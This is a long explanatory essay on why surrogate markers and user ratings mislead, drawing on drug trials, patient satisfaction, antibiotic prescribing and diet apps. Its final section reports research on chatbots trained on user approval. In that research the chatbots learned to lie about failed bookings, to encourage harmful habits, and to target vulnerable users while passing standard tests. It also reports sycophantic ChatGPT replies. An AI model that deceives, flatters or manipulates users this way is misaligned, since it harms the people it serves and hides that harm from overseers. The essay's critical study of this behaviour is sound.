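Once doctors know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received shouldn't improve their prediction of the clinical outcome. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the same requirement in causal terms, saying that the marker must capture the treatment's whole effect on the clinical outcome, with no effect by another route.

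Suppose a drug lowers a blood marker linked to heart disease. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to the drug and 1,000 to a placebo. In the placebo group, half the patients have a high marker and a 20% risk of death, and the other half have a low marker and a 10% risk. The drug moves 200 people from high to low, which prevents 20 deaths, or 2 per 100 people treated. But the drug also damages the liver, which adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

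| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high marker | 500 | 300 |
| Deaths among them | 100 (20%) | 75 (25%) |
| People with a low marker | 500 | 700 |
| Deaths among them | 50 (10%) | 105 (15%) |
| All deaths | 150 (15%) | 180 (18%) |

The drug prevents 2 deaths per 100 people but causes 5, so 3 more people per 100 die. This is the surrogate paradox, because the drug increases deaths even though it improves the marker and people with a better marker die less often in both groups. The marker fails Prentice's criterion, since people with a low marker have a 15% risk of death on the drug and a 10% risk on placebo.

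An app whose users all took the drug would have only the data in the right-hand column. It would correctly find that users with a low marker were less likely to die than users with a high one. If it then recommended a higher dose to lower the marker further, it could kill more people, and the app couldn't detect the mistake from its data.

Prentice's criterion is hard to use. Researchers want surrogates so that they don't have to wait for clinical outcomes, but checking the criterion requires a trial that has already measured those outcomes. Chen and colleagues add that methods using a single trial are so strict that they may work well only for an ideal surrogate. Researchers therefore often pool several trials and check whether the drugs that improve the marker most also help patients most. Combining several markers may also predict later outcomes better than using one. But a new drug can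 still have a harmful effect that none of the earlier drugs had.

### Markers that held up

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is one of the best surrogates. Ayupova and colleagues describe its reduction as a reliable predictor of slower disease progression and a lower risk of AIDS. It works well because the virus causes the damage and the drugs stop it from multiplying. A marker on the main path from cause to illness is a more reliable guide than one that merely accompanies the illness, though the drugs can still have side effects.

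A marker connected to the right disease can still be a poor guide to whether a drug helps patients. Chen and colleagues list zidovudine, an early HIV drug, with flecainide among the drugs whose original markers turned out to predict clinical outcomes poorly.

LDL cholesterol is another widely accepted surrogate, because lowering it generally reduces the risk of a heart attack. Ayupova and colleagues contrast it with HDL, which drugs have raised without reliably reducing heart attacks. But torcetrapib lowered LDL and increased cardiovascular events, so a drug that lowers LDL isn't necessarily safe.

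Amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is a recent and disputed case. The FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab in 2021 and lecanemab in January 2023 because they removed amyloid. A larger trial had found by September 2022 that lecanemab slowed patients' decline, and the FDA used that trial to grant the drug regular approval in July 2023. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work for Biogen, a company that helped develop both drugs, argue that the evidence supports amyloid as a surrogate. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, expect the drugs to have a limited effect on cognitive decline and point to serious risks of brain swelling and bleeding. A marker may correctly predict that a drug helps without showing that the benefit justifies the risks.

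### What became of accelerated cancer drugs?

Cancer drugs provide the largest record of what happens after a drug is approved based on a marker. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 indications that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had gained regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still awaiting a decision.

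Most of the early evidence was limited. Of the 133 indications with a final decision, 84% had relied mainly on response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrank by a set amount. The typical trial had 130 patients, and 68% of trials had no comparison group. Tumors rarely shrink much on their own, so a trial without a comparison group can show that a drug acts on the cancer, but not that it helps patients live longer.

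Regular approval didn't necessarily mean longer or better lives either. Tibau and colleagues found a significant improvement in survival for 34 of the 102 converted indications. Only 35 of the confirmatory trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. Some of the other drugs may help too, since a trial can miss a survival gain if it is too small or if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows. But *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers used surrogates again in the confirmatory trial for more than half of accelerated approvals.

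Drugs for cancers of the digestive system have a similar record. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 trials that led to approval and used a surrogate as the main outcome. Seven found a statistically significant gain in survival. Of the 21 that measured quality of life, five found an improvement. One drug, nivolumab, received accelerated approval for liver cancer after tumors shrank in 14.3% of patients. It then failed in a trial against sorafenib, an older drug, and the company withdrew the indication.

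The strength of the early evidence helps predict which drugs will fail. Tibau and colleagues rated each original trial on a European scale of clinical benefit. Indications with a low rating had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 14.3). Drugs aimed at a specific genetic change in the tumor had about a quarter of the odds of other drugs. So did drugs that the FDA had labeled breakthrough therapies, meaning that early results suggested a substantial improvement over existing treatment. These are associations in a fairly small group of drugs, but they suggest that a large effect with a clear biological explanation deserves more trust than a small effect without one.

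Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten patients' exposure to drugs that fail. Withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years when a trial was already running at the time of approval, compared with 7.3 years when none was. The association between an early start and success disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

Withdrawals can also be slow outside cancer. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no meaningful reduction in premature births or improvement in newborns' health, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. Wang and colleagues give several reasons for such delays: regulators have to follow due process, the evidence may be ambiguous, companies dispute it, and patients and doctors may believe that the drug works.

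### Who gained from early access?

When a drug works, waiting for better evidence also causes deaths. Imatinib greatly improved the outlook for people with chronic myeloid leukemia, and it reached patients through accelerated approval. To estimate the overall gain, Naci and colleagues studied 90 cancer indications approved between 2012 and 2020. They counted people on Medicare, the US insurance program for older adults, who received these drugs before the FDA's final decision or the end of 2020.

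About 178,700 people got a drug early. For 45% of them, the drug extended survival in trials, and for 17%, the drug's indication was later withdrawn. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of nearly one year for each person who received a drug that extended survival. This is a large benefit, though the estimate comes from a model that projects survival from trial results.

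Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. The average benefit is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of any particular drug. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on early access, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. For breast cancer drugs, it spent $4.5 million per year of life gained.

These results don't support banning every use of surrogates. Someone with an advanced cancer and no good treatment may reasonably accept a drug that has only been shown to shrink tumors. A healthy person choosing a diet has less to gain and can usually wait or pick a safer plan, so accepting the same uncertainty is harder to justify.

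### What an app trained on user reports would lack

CAST's doctors could hardly have spotted the danger by watching their own patients. Some people die after a heart attack anyway, and a doctor with 21 patients on the drugs would have had about one extra death in ten months. Unlike the liquid-protein deaths, these deaths looked like the result of the disease the drugs were supposed to treat, so only a randomized comparison could reveal the extra ones.

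An operator could randomize advice quite easily, since OpenAI already tries candidate models on a small share of users, but a randomized test can't detect a harm that nobody records.

Researchers running drug trials record deaths and serious illnesses even when the main outcome is a marker. Independent safety boards check the results while a trial is running, as they did in CAST and the torcetrapib trial. After approval, regulators keep collecting reports of harm. These systems still miss cases, but when an app relies only on voluntary reports, its operators can't tell whether a user who stops reporting has died or lost interest.

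Accelerated approval also obliges a company to find out whether its drug works. Ayupova and colleagues describe a stricter European version, in which conditional authorization lasts one year and the company must renew it until the evidence is complete. This duty does not cover every drug approved on a surrogate. According to Wang and colleagues, most new cancer drugs in the United States rely on surrogates, but only 29% of cancer approvals between 2006 and 2023 used the accelerated pathway. A recommender trained on user reports usually has no such deadline. If a severe diet gets good reports at eight weeks, the app can keep recommending it for years without anyone checking what happened to the people who followed it.

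## Can people tell whether advice has helped them?

People can usually tell whether they feel better, but it is harder to know whether the advice is the reason, because they can't see how they would have felt without it. They also can't feel a rise of a few percentage points in their risk of dying. Trials of heart-failure drugs found that a treatment can make people feel better and still shorten their lives.

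### Drugs that relieved symptoms and raised the death rate

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, which leaves people tired and short of breath. Vesnarinone, a drug that makes the heart muscle contract more strongly, looked like a promising treatment. *Effects of vesnarinone on morbidity and mortality in patients with heart failure*, published in 1993, reports a six-month trial in which 26 patients taking 60 mg a day died or got worse, compared with 50 on placebo. The drug cut the risk of death by 62% (95% confidence interval 28% to 80%), and it improved quality of life more than placebo did over 12 weeks.

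A much larger trial, VEST, then compared two doses with a placebo in 3,833 patients. The American College of Cardiology's *Vesnarinone Survival Trial* (2010) gives the preliminary results.

| | Placebo | 30 mg a day | 60 mg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,283 | 1,275 | 1,275 |
| Deaths | 239 (18.6%) | 266 (20.9%) | 289 (22.7%) |
| Annual death rate | 23.5% | 26.5% | 29.1% |

The dose that had looked good in 1993 led to about one extra death for every 25 patients, most of them sudden. The smaller increase at 30 mg could be due to chance. Vesnarinone had no lasting benefit for quality of life or the other outcomes. The 1993 trial had recorded only 76 deaths or cases of worsening across both groups, so luck may have contributed to its result. An app that asked patients how they felt at 12 weeks, as the 1993 researchers did, could easily have collected favorable reports about a drug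 that raised their risk of death.

Flosequinan is a clearer case of patients feeling better on a harmful drug. It widens blood vessels and makes the heart beat faster and harder. *Long-Term Effects of Flosequinan on the Morbidity and Mortality of Patients* (Packer, Pitt and colleagues, 2017) gives the main results, delayed by 24 years, of a trial of 2,354 patients in which the drug increased the risk of death. In the first month, patients on flosequinan were more likely than those on placebo to report improved well-being, and their heart failure was less likely to get worse. When the trial ended and everyone stopped the tablets, the flosequinan group was more likely to report symptoms or need treatment for worsening heart failure.

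The patients' reports were accurate. Someone who felt better after starting flosequinan and worse after stopping it would have run a sensible experiment and correctly concluded that the drug eased their symptoms. But an experiment like this on one person can't measure a risk of death.

Milrinone, another drug that strengthens the heartbeat, improved measurements of blood flow. *Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (1991) describes the PROMISE trial, which randomly assigned 1,088 patients to milrinone or placebo and followed them for a median of about six months. The death rate was 28% higher on milrinone (95% confidence interval 1% to 61%), and patients taking it also fainted more often and were hospitalized more often (44% versus 39%). The American College of Cardiology's *The Effects of Oral Milrinone on Mortality in Severe Chronic Heart failure* (2010)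 reports 168 deaths (30%) on milrinone and 127 (24%) on placebo, with no improvement in symptoms or in what patients could do. Patients' own reports would therefore have been a better guide than the blood flow measurements in this trial, though they still wouldn't have revealed the extra deaths.

Some patients may reasonably accept a shorter life in exchange for a more comfortable one. *Twelve-Month Survival on Chronic Continuous Milrinone Infusion and Proarrhythmic Complications* describes the growing use of long-term milrinone infusions to relieve symptoms in people with advanced heart failure, including those who can't have a transplant or a mechanical pump. Patients can make that choice only if someone has measured both how much the treatment relieves symptoms and how risky it is.

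### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

Health systems already reward high patient ratings. In the 2014 fiscal year, surveys of patients' experiences made up 30% of the score that US hospitals received in a program tying payment to quality, according to Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a US national survey in which 51,946 adults rated their care from 0 to 10 and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers could check death records for 36,428 of these adults, over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter died at 1.26 times the rate of the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53), after adjustment for age, income, insurance, chronic disease, self-rated health and earlier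 use of health care. The most satisfied patients also had 8.8% higher health spending the next year and were more likely to be admitted to the hospital.

Fenton and colleagues suggested that some doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that have little benefit and can cause harm. They cited research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order unnecessary services, such as advanced scans for new back pain. Another possibility is that very sick people rely on their doctors more and rate them higher. To check this, they left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. The ratio rose to 1.44, which counts against that explanation, though a survey can miss a lot about how sick someone is.

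*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* reanalyzes the same data. According to a summary by Hays, who considers the estimated effect implausibly large, only 21% of the deaths had causes that health care could have prevented. For those deaths, the ratio was 1.23, which could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence against Fenton and colleagues than it may seem, because 1.23 is almost the same as their 1.26 and is based on only about 270 deaths.

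The timing of the ratings is a bigger problem. More than half of the patients in the most satisfied quarter gave lower ratings a year later. Those who were in the top quarter both years died at 1.09 times the rate of those who were in the bottom quarter both years, a difference that could easily be chance. If care that pleases patients were dangerous, people who got it two years in a row should have been at higher risk. The reanalysis also tested each question separately, and only the one about having enough time with the doctor was clearly linked to death. That may be because doctors spend longer with sicker patients.

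Other studies point the opposite way. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a 2014 review by Anhang Price, Elliott, Hays and colleagues, links better patient experiences to better clinical outcomes and safer hospital care. The Fenton study therefore doesn't establish that satisfying patients increases their risk of death. Patients can usefully rate how well a doctor communicates, but those ratings are a poor basis for predicting who will live longer.

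### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

There is more direct evidence that ratings can reward unnecessary treatment. Viruses cause most coughs, colds and sore throats, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. NEJM Journal Watch describes an analysis of 8,437 remote visits for such infections on a US telemedicine service, where doctors prescribed antibiotics in 66% of visits. Patients gave five stars after 72% of visits without a prescription and 86% of visits with a prescription for something other than an antibiotic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?* The odds of five stars were more than three times as high with an antibiotic as without a prescription, and tripling the odds would raise 72% to about 89%.

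Parents seem to respond the same way. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that clinicians who prescribed antibiotics for children were more than three times as likely to get a five-star rating.

A later study, *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, examined a service that was trying to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. According to CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist*, an antibiotic prescription was still associated with 2.56 times the odds of a five-star rating (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 3.23), and other prescriptions with 1.55 times the odds. Each extra minute of conversation raised the odds by 3%. At that rate, a doctor would need to talk with a patient for about half an hour longer to raise the odds as much as an antibiotic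 prescription did.

More than 95% of visits to this service got five stars, so a doctor who withheld antibiotics had little to lose. But given enough visits, an algorithm trained on the ratings could detect even a small difference in average ratings and might recommend antibiotics more often because of it.

The telemedicine studies didn't assign prescriptions at random, so patients who got antibiotics may have differed in other ways. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* found a narrower effect among people with a cough in several countries. About 95% were satisfied with their visit, and going without antibiotics affected satisfaction only among those who had hoped for them.

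*Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* covers three trials that compared immediate prescriptions with delayed ones, which patients can use later if they don't improve. In one trial, 77% of patients with a delayed prescription were satisfied, compared with 91% of those who got antibiotics immediately. In the other two, satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

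More worryingly, in two of three trials, immediate treatment made patients more likely to believe that antibiotics were effective for their illness. In one, 87% of those who got antibiotics immediately believed this, compared with 60% of those with a delayed prescription. In the other, the figures were 76% and 46%. The third trial found no difference. People who take an antibiotic for a cold and then recover may credit the drug, even if they would have recovered just as quickly without it. They may then ask for antibiotics next time and give another good rating when they get them.

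### The British trial of GPT-4o's advice

People can make the same mistake about a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested this in a randomized trial run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Participants chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their situation, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most popular models at the time.

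The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine versions of the conversation. In eight, GPT-4o discussed the person's chosen problem. These eight differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, had to give concrete suggestions, and could see the participant's personal information. In the ninth, the control, it talked with participants about their hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later for a second set of questions.

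A separate AI model checked every answer and replaced any it flagged as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages might have contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these. The trial therefore tested reasonably sound advice and can't show how people would rate dangerous advice.

Among people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of controls, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice was more consequential, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it.

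The researchers then asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" They also combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life into a single well-being score.

| | Personal advice | Hobbies (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported following the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Value of the advice, followers minus nonfollowers (five-point scale) | +1.00 | +0.98 |
| Change in well-being after 2–3 weeks, followers minus nonfollowers | +0.11 | +0.17 |

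Suppose an operator had only the column for personal advice. Three quarters of users followed the advice, and they rated it one point higher and improved more in well-being than those who ignored it. This would look like good evidence that the advice worked, with the nonfollowers as a comparison group.

But the controls had almost the same gaps after talking about hobbies, so help with a personal problem can't have produced them. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. Some participants may also say they followed the advice, and that they feel better, because they think the researchers want to hear it. The wording of the question probably widened the gap in ratings too, since someone who hadn't followed any advice had little reason to say it had helped.

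Comparing everyone who discussed a personal problem with everyone in the control group avoids this error, because people were assigned to the groups at random. After two to three weeks, well-being was 0.02 points lower in the personal-advice group, a difference consistent with no effect (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, the gap had been 0.09 points, perhaps because talking about a hobby is more pleasant than talking about a problem. In every group, about 6–8% of people had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up.

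People whose advice drew on their personal information had slightly higher well-being than people whose advice did not, but no higher than the control group. An operator that rewarded the model for getting people to follow its advice would also have favored personalization, and would have overestimated how much it helped.

The trial doesn't prove that GPT-4o's advice was useless. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't compare either conversation with having none. Two to three weeks is also too short for a career change or a new exercise habit to bring benefits. Participants had only one conversation, whereas many people consult a chatbot repeatedly.

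Repeated use can itself change how people judge a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Their views of its competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. If an app's ratings rise over a week, users may just be getting used to it.

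### Who is left to report in diet programs?

Luettgau and colleagues paid participants and heard back from nearly all of them. In ordinary programs, reporting rates can be very low, and operators rarely know the rates they need for the earlier selective-reporting formula.

Szypula, Jarvstad and colleagues, in *Personalizing a Weight Loss Program Using Cognitive-Behavioral Phenotypes to Improve Engagement*, studied a free digital weight-loss program in Britain. In 2024, 148 members completed a quiz about their eating and thinking habits and then received weekly advice matched to their answers for seven weeks. They averaged 257 recorded actions in the app, compared with 159 among members from a year earlier who hadn't received the advice. They also lost slightly more weight, 2.2 kg compared with 1.6 kg, but that difference could be due to chance.

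Members who opened more of the advice also used the app more (correlation 0.48), but they didn't lose more weight (correlation −0.07). An operator that judged the advice by app use would have considered it a success. Members weren't assigned at random, so even their higher app use may partly reflect the motivation of people willing to complete a quiz.

Only 16 of the 148 members gave usable feedback on the advice. On average, they rated its helpfulness at 3.75 out of 5, but gave only 3.25 to the statement that it had helped them lose weight. One participant wrote that "it was all useful, except I haven't lost very much weight." Depending on how the other 132 members would have rated the advice, the average helpfulness rating could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 4.9, so the feedback is almost no guide to what the typical member thought.

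People a program doesn't help can also leave before anyone asks them for feedback. Hendrie's *Weight Loss Patterns and Outcomes Over 12 Months* covered 24,035 of the about 155,000 people who had joined an Australian online diet program. Those included had completed at least 12 weeks, recorded their weight and paid for about a year or longer. Their average weight loss depended on how the study handled missing weights, and an earlier report had found a smaller loss among everyone who joined.

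| Members counted | Number | Average weight loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the earlier report | More than 60,000 | 2.8 kg |
| Long-term members, with missing weights estimated | 24,035 | 5.5 kg at 12 months |
| Long-term members who recorded a weight at 12 months | 9,413 | 6.3 kg at 12 months |
| Long-term members with weights at all four checks | 6,602 | 7.8 kg at 12 months |

Members with complete records lost nearly three times as much weight as the average person in the earlier report, but they were only about 4% of those who joined. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers different years and isn't a 12-month result. Still, people often leave weight-loss programs because they are losing less than they had hoped, so paying for a full year is partly a sign of success.

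Hendrie was open about who the study included and used the lowest of the three 12-month estimates as the main result. By that estimate, 12,573 people had lost at least 5% of their weight after a year, which is just over half of the long-term members but only 8% of everyone who joined. Nobody knows how many of the others who joined succeeded. An advertisement could truthfully say that half of long-term members succeed, and a new customer could easily mistake that for their own chances.

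### What self-reports measure well

Operators should still consider what users report. No blood test or scan measures pain, fatigue or nausea directly, and the person who has them is the best source. The flosequinan patients noticed the drug's benefit within a month and its loss soon after they stopped taking it. Hays similarly notes that patients know best whether a doctor explained things clearly and whether they could get an appointment.

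Luettgau and colleagues also relied on self-reports. These were informative because the researchers asked nearly everyone the same questions at the same times and had a randomly assigned comparison group. Ratings from satisfied users lack both the systematic questioning and the comparison group.

*Heart failure and health related quality of life* lists three situations in which patients' reports of their quality of life are especially useful. The first is when the treatments being compared are unlikely to differ much in survival. The second is when a treatment saves lives but has serious side effects, so patients must weigh survival against side effects. The third is when people with few or no symptoms take a treatment for a long time, because it could easily make them feel worse than the condition does. Many diets fit the third. If two diets are equally safe and effective, the one that leaves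 people less hungry and tired is better, and only the dieters can say which one that is.

The chatbot could therefore have learned more by asking the man with the wedding whether he felt dizzy when he stood up, how tired he was, and whether he had pain in his upper abdomen after meals, a common symptom of gallstones. Any of these symptoms would have been a reason to see a doctor. Their absence would have been less informative, because most of the people who died on liquid protein had felt very well.

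## Have AI systems learned harmful advice from user approval?

In simulations, chatbots trained on user approval have learned to encourage substance abuse, theft and violence. The closest case in a real product is the overly agreeable ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Chatbots also give poor diet advice, but the studies that found this don't show that training on approval caused it.

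### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when a developer trains it directly on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users, because repeated trials on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Each round of training had four steps:

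1. The chatbot replied to simulated users with a wide range of problems and backgrounds.
2. A second model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They adjusted the chatbot to make the first kind of reply more likely and the second kind less likely, then began again with the new version.

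In the therapy setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue, such as gambling, drinking or smoking, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. In the action-advice setting, users were undecided about whether to do something risky, such as start smoking or neglect their medication. If the chatbot's reply led a user to go ahead, the user had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. A crash dieter who reports good results after three weeks gives similar feedback.

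Before this training, the chatbot behaved acceptably except in some cases in the action-advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy conversations about the most dangerous problems, the rate of harmful replies to users who rewarded encouragement reached 100%. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

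In the action-advice setting, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice, which made users much more likely to go ahead. In a third setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Users gave it good ratings because they wouldn't discover the failure until later.

The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge which replies were harmful. It was worse at recognizing milder harms, and often failed to flag replies that encouraged overeating or overspending unless it was also shown that the user was gullible. Harmful behavior also increased in three sizes of Gemma 2, another family of models, so the results weren't specific to one chatbot.

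### How the chatbot singled out 2% of users

Most people probably don't reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction. Williams and Carroll therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated harmful encouragement highly. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while treating almost everyone else appropriately.

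To see why training favors this, suppose vulnerable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a careful reply 5, while everyone else rates the harmful reply 2 and the careful reply 8.

| Chatbot's behavior | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 7.94 |
| Harmful with everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.08 points, which an operator would hardly notice, but it is still the highest-scoring behavior. It depends on recognizing who is vulnerable. If *p* is the probability that a user is vulnerable, a harmful reply earns more on average only when

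4*p* > 6(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is above 60%. The chatbot therefore needs clues.

The chatbot could use almost any clue to target vulnerable users. In one version of the experiment, the only difference between the groups was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster than when the profiles described gullibility. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A health app would often have better clues than these, such as a long history of diets or several messages a day about weight.

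Standard tests missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy (unjustified agreement with or praise of the user) and one for toxic language. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users had been vulnerable, their scores did not differ at all, because the test questions didn't contain the clues that set off the harmful replies.

### Safety data and filters

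The researchers tried two ways to keep the benefits of user ratings without the harm. First, they mixed in examples from published safety datasets, which teach a model to prefer harmless answers. This had little effect on harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded the problem was solved.

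Second, they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced harmful behavior, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed.

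Asking the chatbot to reason in writing before it replied didn't help much either. The reasoning almost never led it to abandon a harmful answer, and usually justified the answer as being for the user's own good.

### How realistic were the simulations?

Williams and Carroll acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic, because booking tools don't fail every time and risky choices don't reliably make people happier with a chatbot. They wanted to show that harmful behavior can emerge under plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it happens in real products. Apart from the added safety data, they trained only on user ratings, whereas OpenAI combines several rewards. The filter was a small model from 2024, and a better one might catch more.

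The assumption that a harmful choice feels good at first fits dieting, including the fatal liquid-protein diets, better than it fits some of the other examples. The larger uncertainty is whether real people give higher ratings to advice that is bad for them.

Williams and colleagues cite some evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and others, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. Those people were judging whether an answer was correct, which is easier than judging whether a diet will be good for them in a year.

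### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

A study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, even when it gives them worse advice about personal conflicts. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* summarizes the results. The researchers tested 11 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed the user's behavior 49% more often than people did when responding to requests for general advice and descriptions of personal conflicts. When users described harmful or illegal behavior, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

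The researchers then recruited more than 2,400 people to try sycophantic and more critical chatbots. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes two of the experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where most human judges had found the person at fault, then read a randomly assigned sycophantic or critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of the two chatbots, also assigned at random.

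| Effect of sycophancy on a seven-point scale | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the published study, they considered the two kinds of chatbot equally objective. An operator choosing between them by user ratings would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to apologize.

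Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with the other person. The experiments were about personal conflicts, and health may be different because people often ask health questions to learn a fact. Nobody trained a chatbot on these ratings, so the study shows that training on them would reward sycophancy, but not how much sycophancy a real training process would produce.

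Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But risky conversations were more common in some areas, including relationships and health.

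In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. When there were signs that the harm had already happened, ratings were below average for two of the three kinds of harm. Some people may therefore approve of this advice until they see its results. Sharma and colleagues can't confirm this because they examined single conversations and didn't follow users over time.

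The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had explicitly trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher too, so a developer can reward this kind of advice without using thumbs-up ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and included more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI concluded in an early assessment that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

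An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main reward has only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The preferred answer changes when the main reward's weight falls below two thirds.

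According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's accounts don't quote any answers about health, but users shared some. One had told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and going through a spiritual awakening. CNN (2025) reports that ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations that celebrated hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg for the example.

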